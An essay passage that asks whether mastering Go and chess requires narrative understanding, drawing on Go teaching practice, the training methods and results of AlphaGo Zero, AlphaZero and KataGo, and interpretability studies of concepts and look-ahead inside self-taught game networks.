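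Stories told after the game can also mislead. In the forum thread *On AI vs human thinking*, Fairbairn argued that human games have an advantage for study because someone can explain them in a way that others have a chance of understanding. Another member had just explained a program's unusual corner play and admitted that he made up the explanation afterwards. A third warned that people who already know the answer will accept reasons that would not otherwise have convinced them. Someone replied that people explain their own intuitive decisions in the same way. If so, a master's sincere account of why she chose a move may be no more reliable than a spectator's.

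A fourth member said he had learned from AI how to surround, kill, connect and count, that he sometimes won, and that he didn't care much about explanations. This is one amateur's report about himself, and he was using vocabulary that people had taught him. Still, it suggests that a player who already knows the concepts can improve by copying moves nobody has explained to him.

### Names, proverbs and reviews

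Much Go teaching consists of naming shapes. Nordic Go Dojo's *On the challenges of English go terminology* describes how its writer became an insei, a trainee in a professional school, in 2011 and had to learn a large Japanese vocabulary to study the game. He also met young professionals every week to practise explaining Go in English. He believes that a more developed language lets people think and communicate more efficiently. However, the names aren't exact. In the forum thread *Japanese names for different types of moves*, a contributor notes that professionals often disagree about which term best fits a move. If two masters can agree that a move is good but disagree about what to call it, they probably don't rely on the name to judge the move.

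A computer model shows how useful patterns can be before they have names. In *A Model of Inter-acquisition of Knowledge and Terms*, Kojima and Yoshikawa (1999) gave a program 1,038 solved problems about killing or saving a group. The program started from four simple rules, such as playing next to an enemy stone. It added one condition or move at a time and kept any rule that applied often enough and was right often enough. The resulting 3,636 patterns performed about as well on 300 new problems as a human amateur of 2 kyu, two grades below first dan.

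The program looked for terms only after that, by compressing parts that many of the patterns shared. It found 412, including the hane, a move that bends around an enemy stone. Kojima and Yoshikawa expected such terms to save memory, speed up further learning and improve play, but said they had not yet tested any of this. Their model therefore supports the idea that patterns are a source of skill, while the benefit of naming them is still a prediction.

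Proverbs attach advice to the names. One of the best known is "the empty triangle is bad." An empty triangle is three stones of one colour on three corners of a small square, with the fourth corner vacant. On the open board, it has seven liberties, while three connected stones in a straight row have eight, so the opponent needs one fewer move to capture the triangle. A beginner who wants to add a stone to a pair but can't calculate what will follow will usually do better if she remembers the proverb.

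The proverb misleads her when the clumsy move achieves something that matters more than shape, such as capturing a large enemy group by filling its last liberty or giving her own group a second eye. The proverb summarizes a comparison that holds in most positions but leaves out the exceptions, so she has to read the position to find out whether it is one. It also doesn't mention a purpose or an opponent. Much of what teachers pass on in words is like this and doesn't depend on stories.

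Teachers use stories to explain games. In an annotated game on GoBase, the commentator stops at move 15 to add an explanation "for the benefit of the weaker players". Black is building a *moyo*, a large framework of potential territory. He wants to tempt White into invading it soon so that he can attack the invaders. From this the reader learns of a plan, an obstacle and an intention to lure the opponent, and she knows what to watch for over the next 20 moves. The commentator evidently thought stronger players could do without the story, which suggests he saw it as a teaching aid.

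Reviewing a game with a teacher works in a similar way but also involves trying out alternatives. After a teaching game, strong Japanese players commonly go back to a position and explore what else could have happened. According to Burmeister and colleagues, this rarely stops them from reconstructing the original game afterwards. A review explains the purposes behind the moves, but it also gives the pupil new positions, correct answers and practice in calculation, so any of these could be the reason if she improves.

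An experiment could separate them, and the nearest one comes from chess. In *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding* (de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt, 2007), novices learned by explaining moves to themselves, predicting moves, or only observing. In a later test, those who had explained the moves checkmated the black king more often than either other group, while predicting was no better than observing. Explaining therefore helped beginners learn, and probably not just by keeping them busy, since predicting also demands attention. But an explanation such as "the rook stops the king from crossing this line" gives a cause and needs no story. The learners also came up with the explanations themselves rather than hearing them from a teacher.

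Figures on practice don't settle whether stories and concepts help human players. In a survey of 81 young players who were or had been in the Dutch national chess training, de Bruin found that rating correlated at 0.45 with hours of serious solitary study and at 0.42 with hours of serious play. Solitary study includes reading chess books, which are full of plans and stories, but it also includes analysing games, and the survey counted the two together.

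No published experiment appears to have taught two groups of beginners the same Go or chess positions, giving one group names and stories and the other only the moves and results. Outside board games, talking or writing about a problem has helped people with one puzzle and hindered them with another. Even a well-run Go or chess trial could not remove the knowledge that adult beginners already have, and experiments with video games have shown how much such knowledge matters.

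## Learning Go from self-play alone

An adult beginner already knows what it means to chase or surround something, but a program can start without that knowledge. AlphaGo had human games to learn from, while its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with little more than the rules and became much stronger.

### What AlphaGo owed to people

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages in AlphaGo's training. The first network learned to predict human moves, and it picked the human's move in 57 per cent of positions it had not seen before. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself until it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Finally, a value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The team had tried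 training the value network on human games, but it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the network could do well in training by recognising the game instead of judging the position.

Human habit also affected how the finished program played. The self-play policy was the stronger player, but the search worked better when the imitation network suggested the moves. The team guessed that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while a network trained to win concentrates on a single one. AlphaGo also used hand-designed features of the position as input, and it evaluated positions partly by rollouts, which are fast, rough games played to the end.

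*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games, hand-made features, or rollouts. A single network takes in the stones and outputs both a policy and a value, replacing the separate networks for each. Its parameters start at random, so its first games are nonsense.

### The training loop

The full method is in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published in *Nature* in October 2017. Given a position, the network outputs a policy p and a value v, which ranges from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

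A tree search then examines the position more closely. For each move it keeps three numbers. P is the probability that the policy gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions it has led to so far, from the point of view of the player choosing. At every point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

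Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves available at that point, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The second half of the formula is a bonus that is large for moves to which the policy assigns a high probability, shrinks as the search visits a move, and slowly grows again while the search visits other moves. When the search reaches a position not yet in its tree, the network evaluates it once, and the result goes into the average for every move on the path to it. AlphaGo Zero repeated this process 1,600 times for each move it played in training, which took about 0.4 seconds per move.

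Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, divided among three moves. The square root of 100 is 10, which gives these scores:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.90 × 10 / 91 = 0.099 | 0.599 |
| B | 0.05 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.05 × 10 / 10 = 0.050 | 0.610 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 × 10 / 2 = 0.250 | 0.550 |

The search tries B next, although the policy gave it only one chance in twenty. C has the largest bonus because the search has visited it only once, but the result was too poor for the bonus to make up the difference. If the three Q values never changed, B would have about 1,000 visits and A about 580 by the time the search reached 1,600. If a deeper look found a strong reply to B, B's average would fall and the search would go back to visiting A.

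After each search, the program divides each move's visits by the total to get a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks its move at random in proportion to π so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search so that even unpromising moves have a chance of being visited. The game continues until both players pass, one side resigns or the game reaches a maximum length. The program then scores it by the rules and records the result as z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

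Each position from the game is now a training example with two desired answers, π for the policy and z for the value. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error, or loss:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result and the actual one. If the network put a position at 0.5 and the player to move won, the term is 0.25; if she lost, it is 2.25. The second term multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the policy's probability for it, adds up the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In the example, after 1,600 visits, π gives B about 63 per cent and the policy gives it 5 per cent, so the term is about 1.9. It would fall to about 0.7 if the policy agreed with the search, so training pushes the policy's probability for B up. The third term is a small penalty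 on large numbers in the network, which makes it less likely to memorise individual games. Here θ stands for all the numbers in the network, and c is a different constant from the earlier one.

The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches. Because a search usually finds better moves than the policy would on its own, the network can improve by training on the results of its own searches. Early in the process its estimates are worthless, and the only reliable information comes from the scores of finished games. To avoid training the network on a weaker player's games, the team had each new version play 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to produce training games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

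The network learns from how often the search visited each move and from who won. It never has to give a reason for a move or connect it with an earlier one.

### Results

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues matched the two programs under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours of thinking time each, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised processors, while the older program used 48.

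A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features. The match doesn't isolate the effect of this human help, because Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in several ways at once.

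The team also trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in amateur games from an online server, which allows a better comparison. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, it gave the highest probability to the move played in 54.3 per cent of positions, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network after three days of training and 51.3 per cent for the larger self-taught network after 40 days.

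Silver and colleagues took this to suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The figures only partly support this. A network that had never seen a human game still chose the same move as professionals about half the time, in a game with some 250 choices per move. The larger, stronger network matched them slightly more often than the smaller one. Professionals and the program evidently had a great deal in common, and the program's advantage must have come largely from the positions where they chose differently and from its search. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network better predicted who won professional games, but the paper's data show a larger error for that network, 0.207 against 0.177.

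The team also measured how much the search contributed by having the network play its most probable move without looking ahead. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the network alone rated 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui (3,144). With search it rated 5,185. The network was therefore very strong without search, but much weaker than the full program.

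### Corner sequences found and dropped

In games played after three hours of training, the program went greedily after captures, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it handled the life and death of groups, territory, and the influence of stones over distant parts of the board. After 70 hours, its games contained several battles at once, and one game ended in a half-point win. The program learned some things in a different order than people do, and it learned ladders surprisingly late.

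Joseki, the standard corner sequences, are the easiest part of human Go knowledge to look for in such games, because each is a definite series of moves. Five joseki common in professional play appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play during the 72 hours. The times Silver and colleagues give are when each sequence first occurred, so they do not show that the program rated it highly at that point.

The team also recorded which corner sequence the program played most often at various stages of training. After ten hours, that sequence contained a weak move. After 47 hours, it was a 3-3 invasion that professionals also play. The invading stone goes on the third line from both edges, underneath a stone the opponent already has in the corner. AlphaGo Zero later abandoned this sequence for a variation that people had not known.

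The worked example shows how a program can drop a sequence in this way. Once the search finds a continuation that does better for one side, it visits that continuation more often, the policy moves towards it, and the old line becomes rare. This shift doesn't show how bad the old line was, because training may settle on one of two sequences even when they are almost equally good.

AlphaGo Zero cannot have copied the sequences it shared with professionals. It had also never met an opponent who expected them, so they do not work merely because the other player expects them, as conventions do. They must be good, or close to good, because of the rules. Professionals took many generations of play, commentary and teaching to reach them, while the program took under three days and had no commentary or teaching.

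### Chess, shogi and a cheaper Go program

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares it with Stockfish, a champion chess program. Stockfish scored positions using a long list of features that people had written into it, such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, and it searched about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero had none of these features and searched about 80,000. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times at one minute a move, winning 28 games and drawing 72. During training, it also came to play each of the 12 most popular human openings.

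This result extends the case beyond Go, where programmers had little human knowledge to leave out. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist ever found successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn from human games or from self-play. In chess, people had written down a good deal of what they knew, and this knowledge had made programs stronger than any human, but a program without it did better than those programs.

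AlphaZero used 5,000 processors to generate its self-play games, and few laboratories could repeat that. David Wu, the developer of KataGo, set out to reduce the computation needed. Like AlphaZero, KataGo starts from random play and never sees a human game. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's method, after 19 days and 4.2 million games on fewer than 30 graphics processors, with about a fiftieth of the computation ELF had needed.

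To find out which components made training faster, Wu trained versions of the program for about two days, each with one component removed, and measured how much longer each took to reach a given strength. Several of the improvements would work in almost any game. One was searching most moves briefly and only a quarter of them thoroughly, which produced more finished games for the same amount of computation. Without it, training took 1.37 times as long. Three other results have more to do with stories and concepts.

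AlphaGo Zero learned only whether it had won or lost, so after a defeat it had no direct information about where on the board it had gone wrong. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point at the end. If it misjudges a group in the upper left, it gets a correction for that area. Training took 1.65 times as long without these predictions. A teacher reviewing a lost game gives similar help when she points to the corner where her pupil went wrong. KataGo gets much of this benefit from a map of the final position, without any account of how the corner was lost.

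KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next move, and training took 1.30 times as long without this. Like predicting ownership, it helps the network learn from its games. But KataGo does not use the prediction when it plays, and the prediction covers only one move by a copy of the same program, so it seems at most a first step towards following an opponent's intentions.

The last result concerns Go knowledge that Wu programmed by hand and gave to the network. It marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that the opponent could not kill even with unlimited extra moves. Without this knowledge and two small rules for finishing games sooner, training took 1.55 times as long. People named and defined these concepts, but none of them describes what a player is trying to do. The version without them still learned to play well,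 only more slowly, so the experiment shows that concepts can help a learner, but not that anyone has to supply them.

Even KataGo needs far more games than a person does. Wu rated it at about the level of a strong professional after roughly a million games, some of them on smaller boards. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play fewer than 200,000. The success of self-play therefore doesn't rule out Kaminsky's suggestion that stories let people learn from so few games.

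### Why a player can ignore the past

A story about a game explains its present state through its past. AlphaGo Zero needed almost none of that history because Go is a game of perfect information, in which both players see everything. Silver and colleagues note at the start of the 2016 paper that every position in such a game has an optimal value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there.

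Working backwards from the end of a game shows why the best move doesn't depend on how a position arose. Once the game is over, the rules determine the result from the stones on the board. One move earlier, the player to move can choose the final position that is best for her, so the value of the earlier position is also determined. A move before that, her opponent chooses among positions whose values are already determined, and so on back to the empty board. At each step, the value depends only on what can happen next.

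A chess problem such as "White to play and mate in two" comes with a diagram and no record of the game. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* explains that the solver has to find an answer to every reply Black could make. She can do this without knowing how White got into such a good position or whether Black has been playing badly.

In Go, a player cannot always tell from the stones alone whether a capture is legal, because the ko rule bans immediate recapture. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore receives the current board together with the seven before it. Some versions of the rule forbid recreating any earlier position, so the list of banned positions can grow with every move. To apply the rule, a player needs only that list, not the order in which the positions occurred or anyone's reasons for creating them. The rule therefore requires less information than even a chronicle, in Carroll's sense,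 contains.

However, the argument applies only to perfect play, and no Go program plays perfectly. A player who cannot work out the true value of a position might learn something from how it arose. The last move often shows where the fighting is, and the last few may reveal what the opponent has overlooked. AlphaGo Zero could pick up such hints from the seven earlier boards it receives. KataGo receives the last five moves even though a separate input already marks the moves that ko forbids. So both networks have some information about the past, although a few moves are not enough to tell the story of a game that lasts 150 or more. The argument also fails when players cannot see everything, as in card games, where an opponent's earlier choices are evidence about her hand.

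### The existence argument

AlphaGo Zero is the obvious counterexample to the claim that mastery always requires narrative understanding. Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. If narrative understanding is necessary for mastering Go, then no system can master Go without it.
2. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go.
3. Nobody gave AlphaGo Zero any narratives, either directly or through human games.
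4. AlphaGo Zero did not develop narrative understanding on its own.

It follows that narrative understanding is not necessary for mastering Go.

The opening premise only spells out what "necessary" means. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero mastered Go is strong but indirect, since it comes from matches against other programs. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against a program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and 89 out of 100 against one that had beaten leading professionals 60 times in a row. Anyone who doubts those results can download KataGo, which also learned from self-play, and play against it.

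A program can master Go in this sense and still be beatable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that were trained specifically to defeat KataGo and succeeded. Someone who thinks mastery requires narrative understanding could reply that a player with such a weakness has not really mastered the game. But this raises the standard from matching the best humans to having no exploitable weakness, and nobody has shown that human champions meet that standard either.

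The training procedure supports the third premise. It included no human games, so human stories about Go could not influence the system through its training data, as they could with the 2016 version of AlphaGo. Even without the fourth premise, this shows that a system can master Go without ever being told a story about the game or shown a game by people who had such stories.

It is harder to tell whether the program made up its own stories. There is some reason to doubt that it developed narrative understanding in the full sense, where it matters who knows what and who is mistaken. In self-play, the same network chooses moves for both sides and both sides see the same board, so there is little reason to track differences between what Black and White believe. Narrative in the thin sense, attributing a plan to a player, is more plausible, because a network that judges positions well might do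 so partly by representing what each side is about to attempt. Neither the loss formula nor the match results can show whether it does, so researchers have had to look inside the networks.

### What people supplied

People supplied AlphaGo Zero with the rules, the design of its network and its goal, so it did not start from nothing. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge the program used. The rules included a scoring method that works even when the players have not settled every boundary. The network treated the board as a 19-by-19 grid, and the program used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position, or swapping the colours, changes nothing essential. It had no other advice about play. All earlier programs had prevented their search from filling in their own eyes, which is usually suicidal, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid this itself.

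This is a fair objection to any claim that the program learned Go without any human knowledge. The paper's phrase "tabula rasa" (a blank slate) fits the program's strategy but not its design. The design also benefited from experience with Go that isn't on the list. Researchers first developed this kind of tree search for Go programs, years before AlphaGo, and spent those years finding out what worked. But the objection weakens the existence argument only if something people supplied was a narrative or served the same function.

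The rules are not a narrative. They define which moves are legal and who has won, and someone can memorize them and still have no idea where to play. Later work also suggests that the general approach does not require them. Dean points out that MuZero (2020), which extended the approach to Atari video games, learned to plan without being given the rules.

The design of the network helps the program more. It looks for the same small patterns everywhere on the board, which suits Go, where a stone's liberties are the points right next to it and the rules are the same in every area. This is a kind of prior knowledge about space that makes some patterns easier to learn than others, but it contains no events or agents. The method also works outside Go. AlphaZero used the same type of network for chess, which suits it less well because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board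 in a single move. AlphaZero also did not use rotations and reflections, even in Go, and it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

The goal comes closest to narrative, because a narrative needs agents who want something. People decided that a win would count as +1 and a loss as −1, and AlphaGo Zero's search, like any tree search, is based on the assumption that both sides want to win. The program therefore began with one idea about purposes, but that idea applies equally to every move in every game. It is no more of a story than "White wanted to mate" was for the long computer checkmate. Choosing between moves required information about which positions lead to wins, and the program had to learn that by playing.

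## What self-taught networks represent

Loukides wrote that AlphaGo had "only data, only patterns". The fourth premise of the existence argument is a similar claim, that AlphaGo Zero did not develop narrative understanding on its own. A trained network consists entirely of numbers, but that doesn't show that it lacks concepts or plans, since people have both and their brains consist entirely of cells. Since 2021, several teams have examined self-taught networks to find out what the numbers represent.

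### Probing and intervention

A network transforms a position layer by layer, and the numbers a layer produces for that position are called the layer's activity. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined a chess network with 20 main layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. Nobody decides in advance what each number should represent, so researchers have to work that out after training.

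A researcher can test whether a layer of a chess network carries the information that the player to move can capture the enemy queen. She collects many thousands of positions, uses an ordinary chess program to check each one for such a capture, and records the numbers that make up the layer's activity. She then trains a probe, a simple model that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict whether the capture is available. If the probe also succeeds on new positions, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

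The probe has to be simple. The network computes its activity from the board, so a more powerful probe could use that activity to find the queen and work out the captures, and its success would not show that the network had worked them out. For the same reason, researchers often train a second probe on the raw board or on an untrained network, and check how much better the first probe does.

Even when a probe succeeds, the network may never use the information the probe found, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher can change the network's activity partway through a calculation and let the calculation continue. If the output changes as she would expect, the information was contributing to it. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, the altered activity may be unlike anything that occurs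 in normal play, and the rest of the calculation may then make no sense.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used only probes. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they tested for concepts from Stockfish 8's scoring formula, such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility and king safety. They also tested for 116 concepts they had defined themselves, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They probed every layer at many stages of a million-step training run.

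Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the tenth layer predicted it with an r² above 0.75, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than always guessing the average. Probes began to detect many other concepts at around 32,000 steps, only 3 per cent of the way through training. A second training run gave similar results.

The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from a few human concepts. Material helped predict them from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books. Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, reached similar conclusions from samples of 100 games between successive versions of the program. He thought the version from 16,000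 steps lost because it misjudged material, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king.

One concept the probes could detect quite accurately was whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network must work out some of the opponent's possible moves as well as its own. But the threat is still a fact about the position, and it exists whether or not the opponent has noticed it.

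The probes did poorly on several human concepts involving pawns. For threats, accuracy peaked in the early layers and then dropped, perhaps because later layers use the information and discard it. Among the probe's most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's score, the team found 12 positions that it rated too highly for White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search will deal with it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take it into account immediately.

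AlphaZero also developed its openings differently from people. In recorded games before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and players took up the alternatives over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. In the Ruy Lopez, two of four training runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability to a reply called the Berlin Defence, while the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred a pawn move. The two replies are about equally good, so the difference came from the random numbers with which each run began. The human preference has a history that someone can tell. Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, and it became fashionable after Kramnik championed it.

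These results count against the claim that the network has learned "only patterns", if that means it contains nothing a chess player would recognise. They don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose moves, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation. The network may also contain concepts that have no human name. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to extract concepts that people did not already have and teach them to grandmasters.

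### The words of Go teachers

Stockfish's concepts are formulas, and a programmer's idea of king safety may differ from a player's. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used Go teachers' words instead. They collected 9,524 full-size games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. The collected games had 458,182 comments, typically about 14 words long. For each of 30 common Go terms, the researchers trained probes to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position contained that term.

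One of the two networks compared had learned to imitate players from 228,000 games and was about as strong as a good club player. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a position whose comment contains a given word, such as "ko", above a position whose comment does not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

"Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scored 0.91 with both networks. "Ko" scored 0.80 with the imitator and 0.86 with ELF, "eye" 0.67 and 0.73, and "cut" 0.64 and 0.65. These modest scores are partly due to the teachers' comments, which don't mention every eye. When the researchers used a fixed rule to decide whether a wall, cut, eye or ladder was present, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98.

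The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across words. The activity of the network that had never seen a human game predicted what teachers would mention at least as well as the activity of the network that had copied people. This is most likely because many of these terms describe features that matter for winning, whoever is playing. But some terms may be predictable from simpler cues. "Fuseki", for example, means the opening, and a probe could probably predict it from the number of stones on the board.

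For comparison, Tomlin and colleagues included 60 ordinary words. Of these, the probes predicted "opponents" best, at 0.85 and 0.89. The researchers' explanation is that the word tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts. They did not intervene on the networks' activity to test its effect, so the result does not establish that the networks represent an opponent.

### Looking ahead inside the network

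A story or a plan needs a sequence of events, and none of the concepts described so far involves one. The best evidence that self-taught networks represent sequences comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. Leela normally uses a tree search, so the program as a whole clearly looks ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the policy network also looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass, with the search switched off.

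They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the team could look for the third move in the numbers for the square where the piece would land.

Their main experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing one piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran it on the original board again, replacing the activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. If the probability of the correct move fell, the original activity on that square had contained information the network needed to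 choose that move.

In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the landing square of the third move lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing the same at the most influential of the 61 less relevant squares in each puzzle had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. The network was therefore using information about a move that White could not make until Black had replied.

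The team also found a route the information takes. Components called attention heads copy information from one square to another, and one of them often copies from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. About 1.5 million numbers control such connections. Setting only the one for this connection to zero was enough, in more than a tenth of the puzzles, to cut a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random numbers.

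This meets the definition of a plan as an intended sequence of moves serving a goal, provided "intended" means only that the later move helps to determine the earlier one. But Jenner and colleagues studied only hard puzzles that Leela solves. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. They did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they tested only one line of play at a time.

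Later work has extended and qualified this finding. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network represents the fifth and seventh moves in longer puzzles, though the seventh seemed close to the limit. He also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative winning line. When he disrupted the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the other, so it evidently represents more than one line. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square of the first move, and in some other types of puzzle no single head had much effect.

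A more serious qualification comes from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which reports the move Leela would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. By criteria similar to those of the earlier study, the network solved 23,601 puzzles and "forgot" 8,648 in this way. The look-ahead was still present in the forgotten puzzles. Interfering with the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

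Most of the forgotten solutions, 87 per cent, involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers shift the choice towards moves that keep the player's king safe and reduce the opponent's threats. When they pushed the activity in the opposite direction, the network recovered the correct move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general collection of puzzles, this raised the success rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, although the network now failed a few puzzles it had solved before.

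Here a human concept, or something close enough to it for the intervention to work, does affect the choice of move. Stockfish's formulas for king safety and threats were stand-ins for whatever the network represents. Rowson described a similar mistake, in which a player calculated correctly but still rejected the winning line, and he blamed the story she was telling herself. In Leela, a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most positions, has the same effect.

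### Plans in a game without an opponent

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse until each stands on a marked square. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Because there is no opponent, no plan a network forms can depend on an idea of what somebody else wants.

Researchers have studied a family of Sokoban-playing networks that learn by trial and error and have no tree search. These networks are recurrent, meaning they carry some of their activity from one step to the next. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), earlier researchers suspected that such a network plans because it performs better with extra time to compute. Showing it the opening position ten times before it has to move raises the share of puzzles it solves by 4.7 per cent.

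In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation inside one of these networks that predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance and helps cause them. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more steps of calculation before it touches a box. The researchers showed that training rewards this. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed for the parts of a plan, watched the plan form, and altered it, which changed what the network did. In their analysis, the planning looks like a search that works forwards from the present and backwards from the goal at once. They also found that plans emerged in training at the same time as the ability to benefit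 from extra thinking time.

A network can therefore learn to plan without human examples, built-in search, or another player. Leela's look-ahead is harder to classify because chess has an opponent, and a sequence of moves that includes the opponent's replies could be the beginning of a story about her.

The available evidence gives little support for that reading. Jenner and colleagues found that the landing square of the opponent's reply was not especially important to the choice of move, and suggested that the reply may usually be too obvious to matter. Cruz found that probes could read some information about the opponent's replies, but when a reply landed on a square of its own, interfering with that square had no significant direct effect. A predicted reply would belong to a narrative, even in the thin sense, only if it came with some representation of what the opponent wants or has overlooked.

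Narrative also involves the past, and the evidence on this point is stronger. For their experiments, Jenner and colleagues retrained Leela to work without the earlier positions it normally receives. Cruz reports that the retrained network performs as well as the original. A network that receives only the present board cannot be using an account of how the game reached that position. AlphaZero receives earlier positions, but McGrath and colleagues describe the benefit as marginal.

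No one in these studies probed for representations of a player's beliefs or purposes, which partly explains the lack of evidence for them. A suitable experiment would take a network that has played several opponents with different habits and present the same position with a different opponent each time. If the network represented each opponent's aims, and altering that representation changed its move, the result would cast serious doubt on the fourth premise. Self-taught networks have concepts and plans, but nothing found in them so far requires a story about agents to explain it.

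### Why ladders came late

These programs' odd weaknesses need another explanation if a lack of stories is not the cause. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in training, yet a human pupil can read a ladder by repeating one simple step, following the diagonal with a finger until it meets a stone or the edge of the board.

A program that starts from random play has no such shortcut. In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela, an amateur who modified a Go program to study this, estimates that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves. A search is unlikely to follow one line that far until the policy already favours each forced move. The network also has trouble with distance, because each layer of the type AlphaGo Zero used combines information only from neighbouring points. Information about a stone in the far corner must therefore pass through many layers to reach the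 point where the ladder starts. These two obstacles probably explain the delay, though nobody appears to have tested this on AlphaGo Zero itself.

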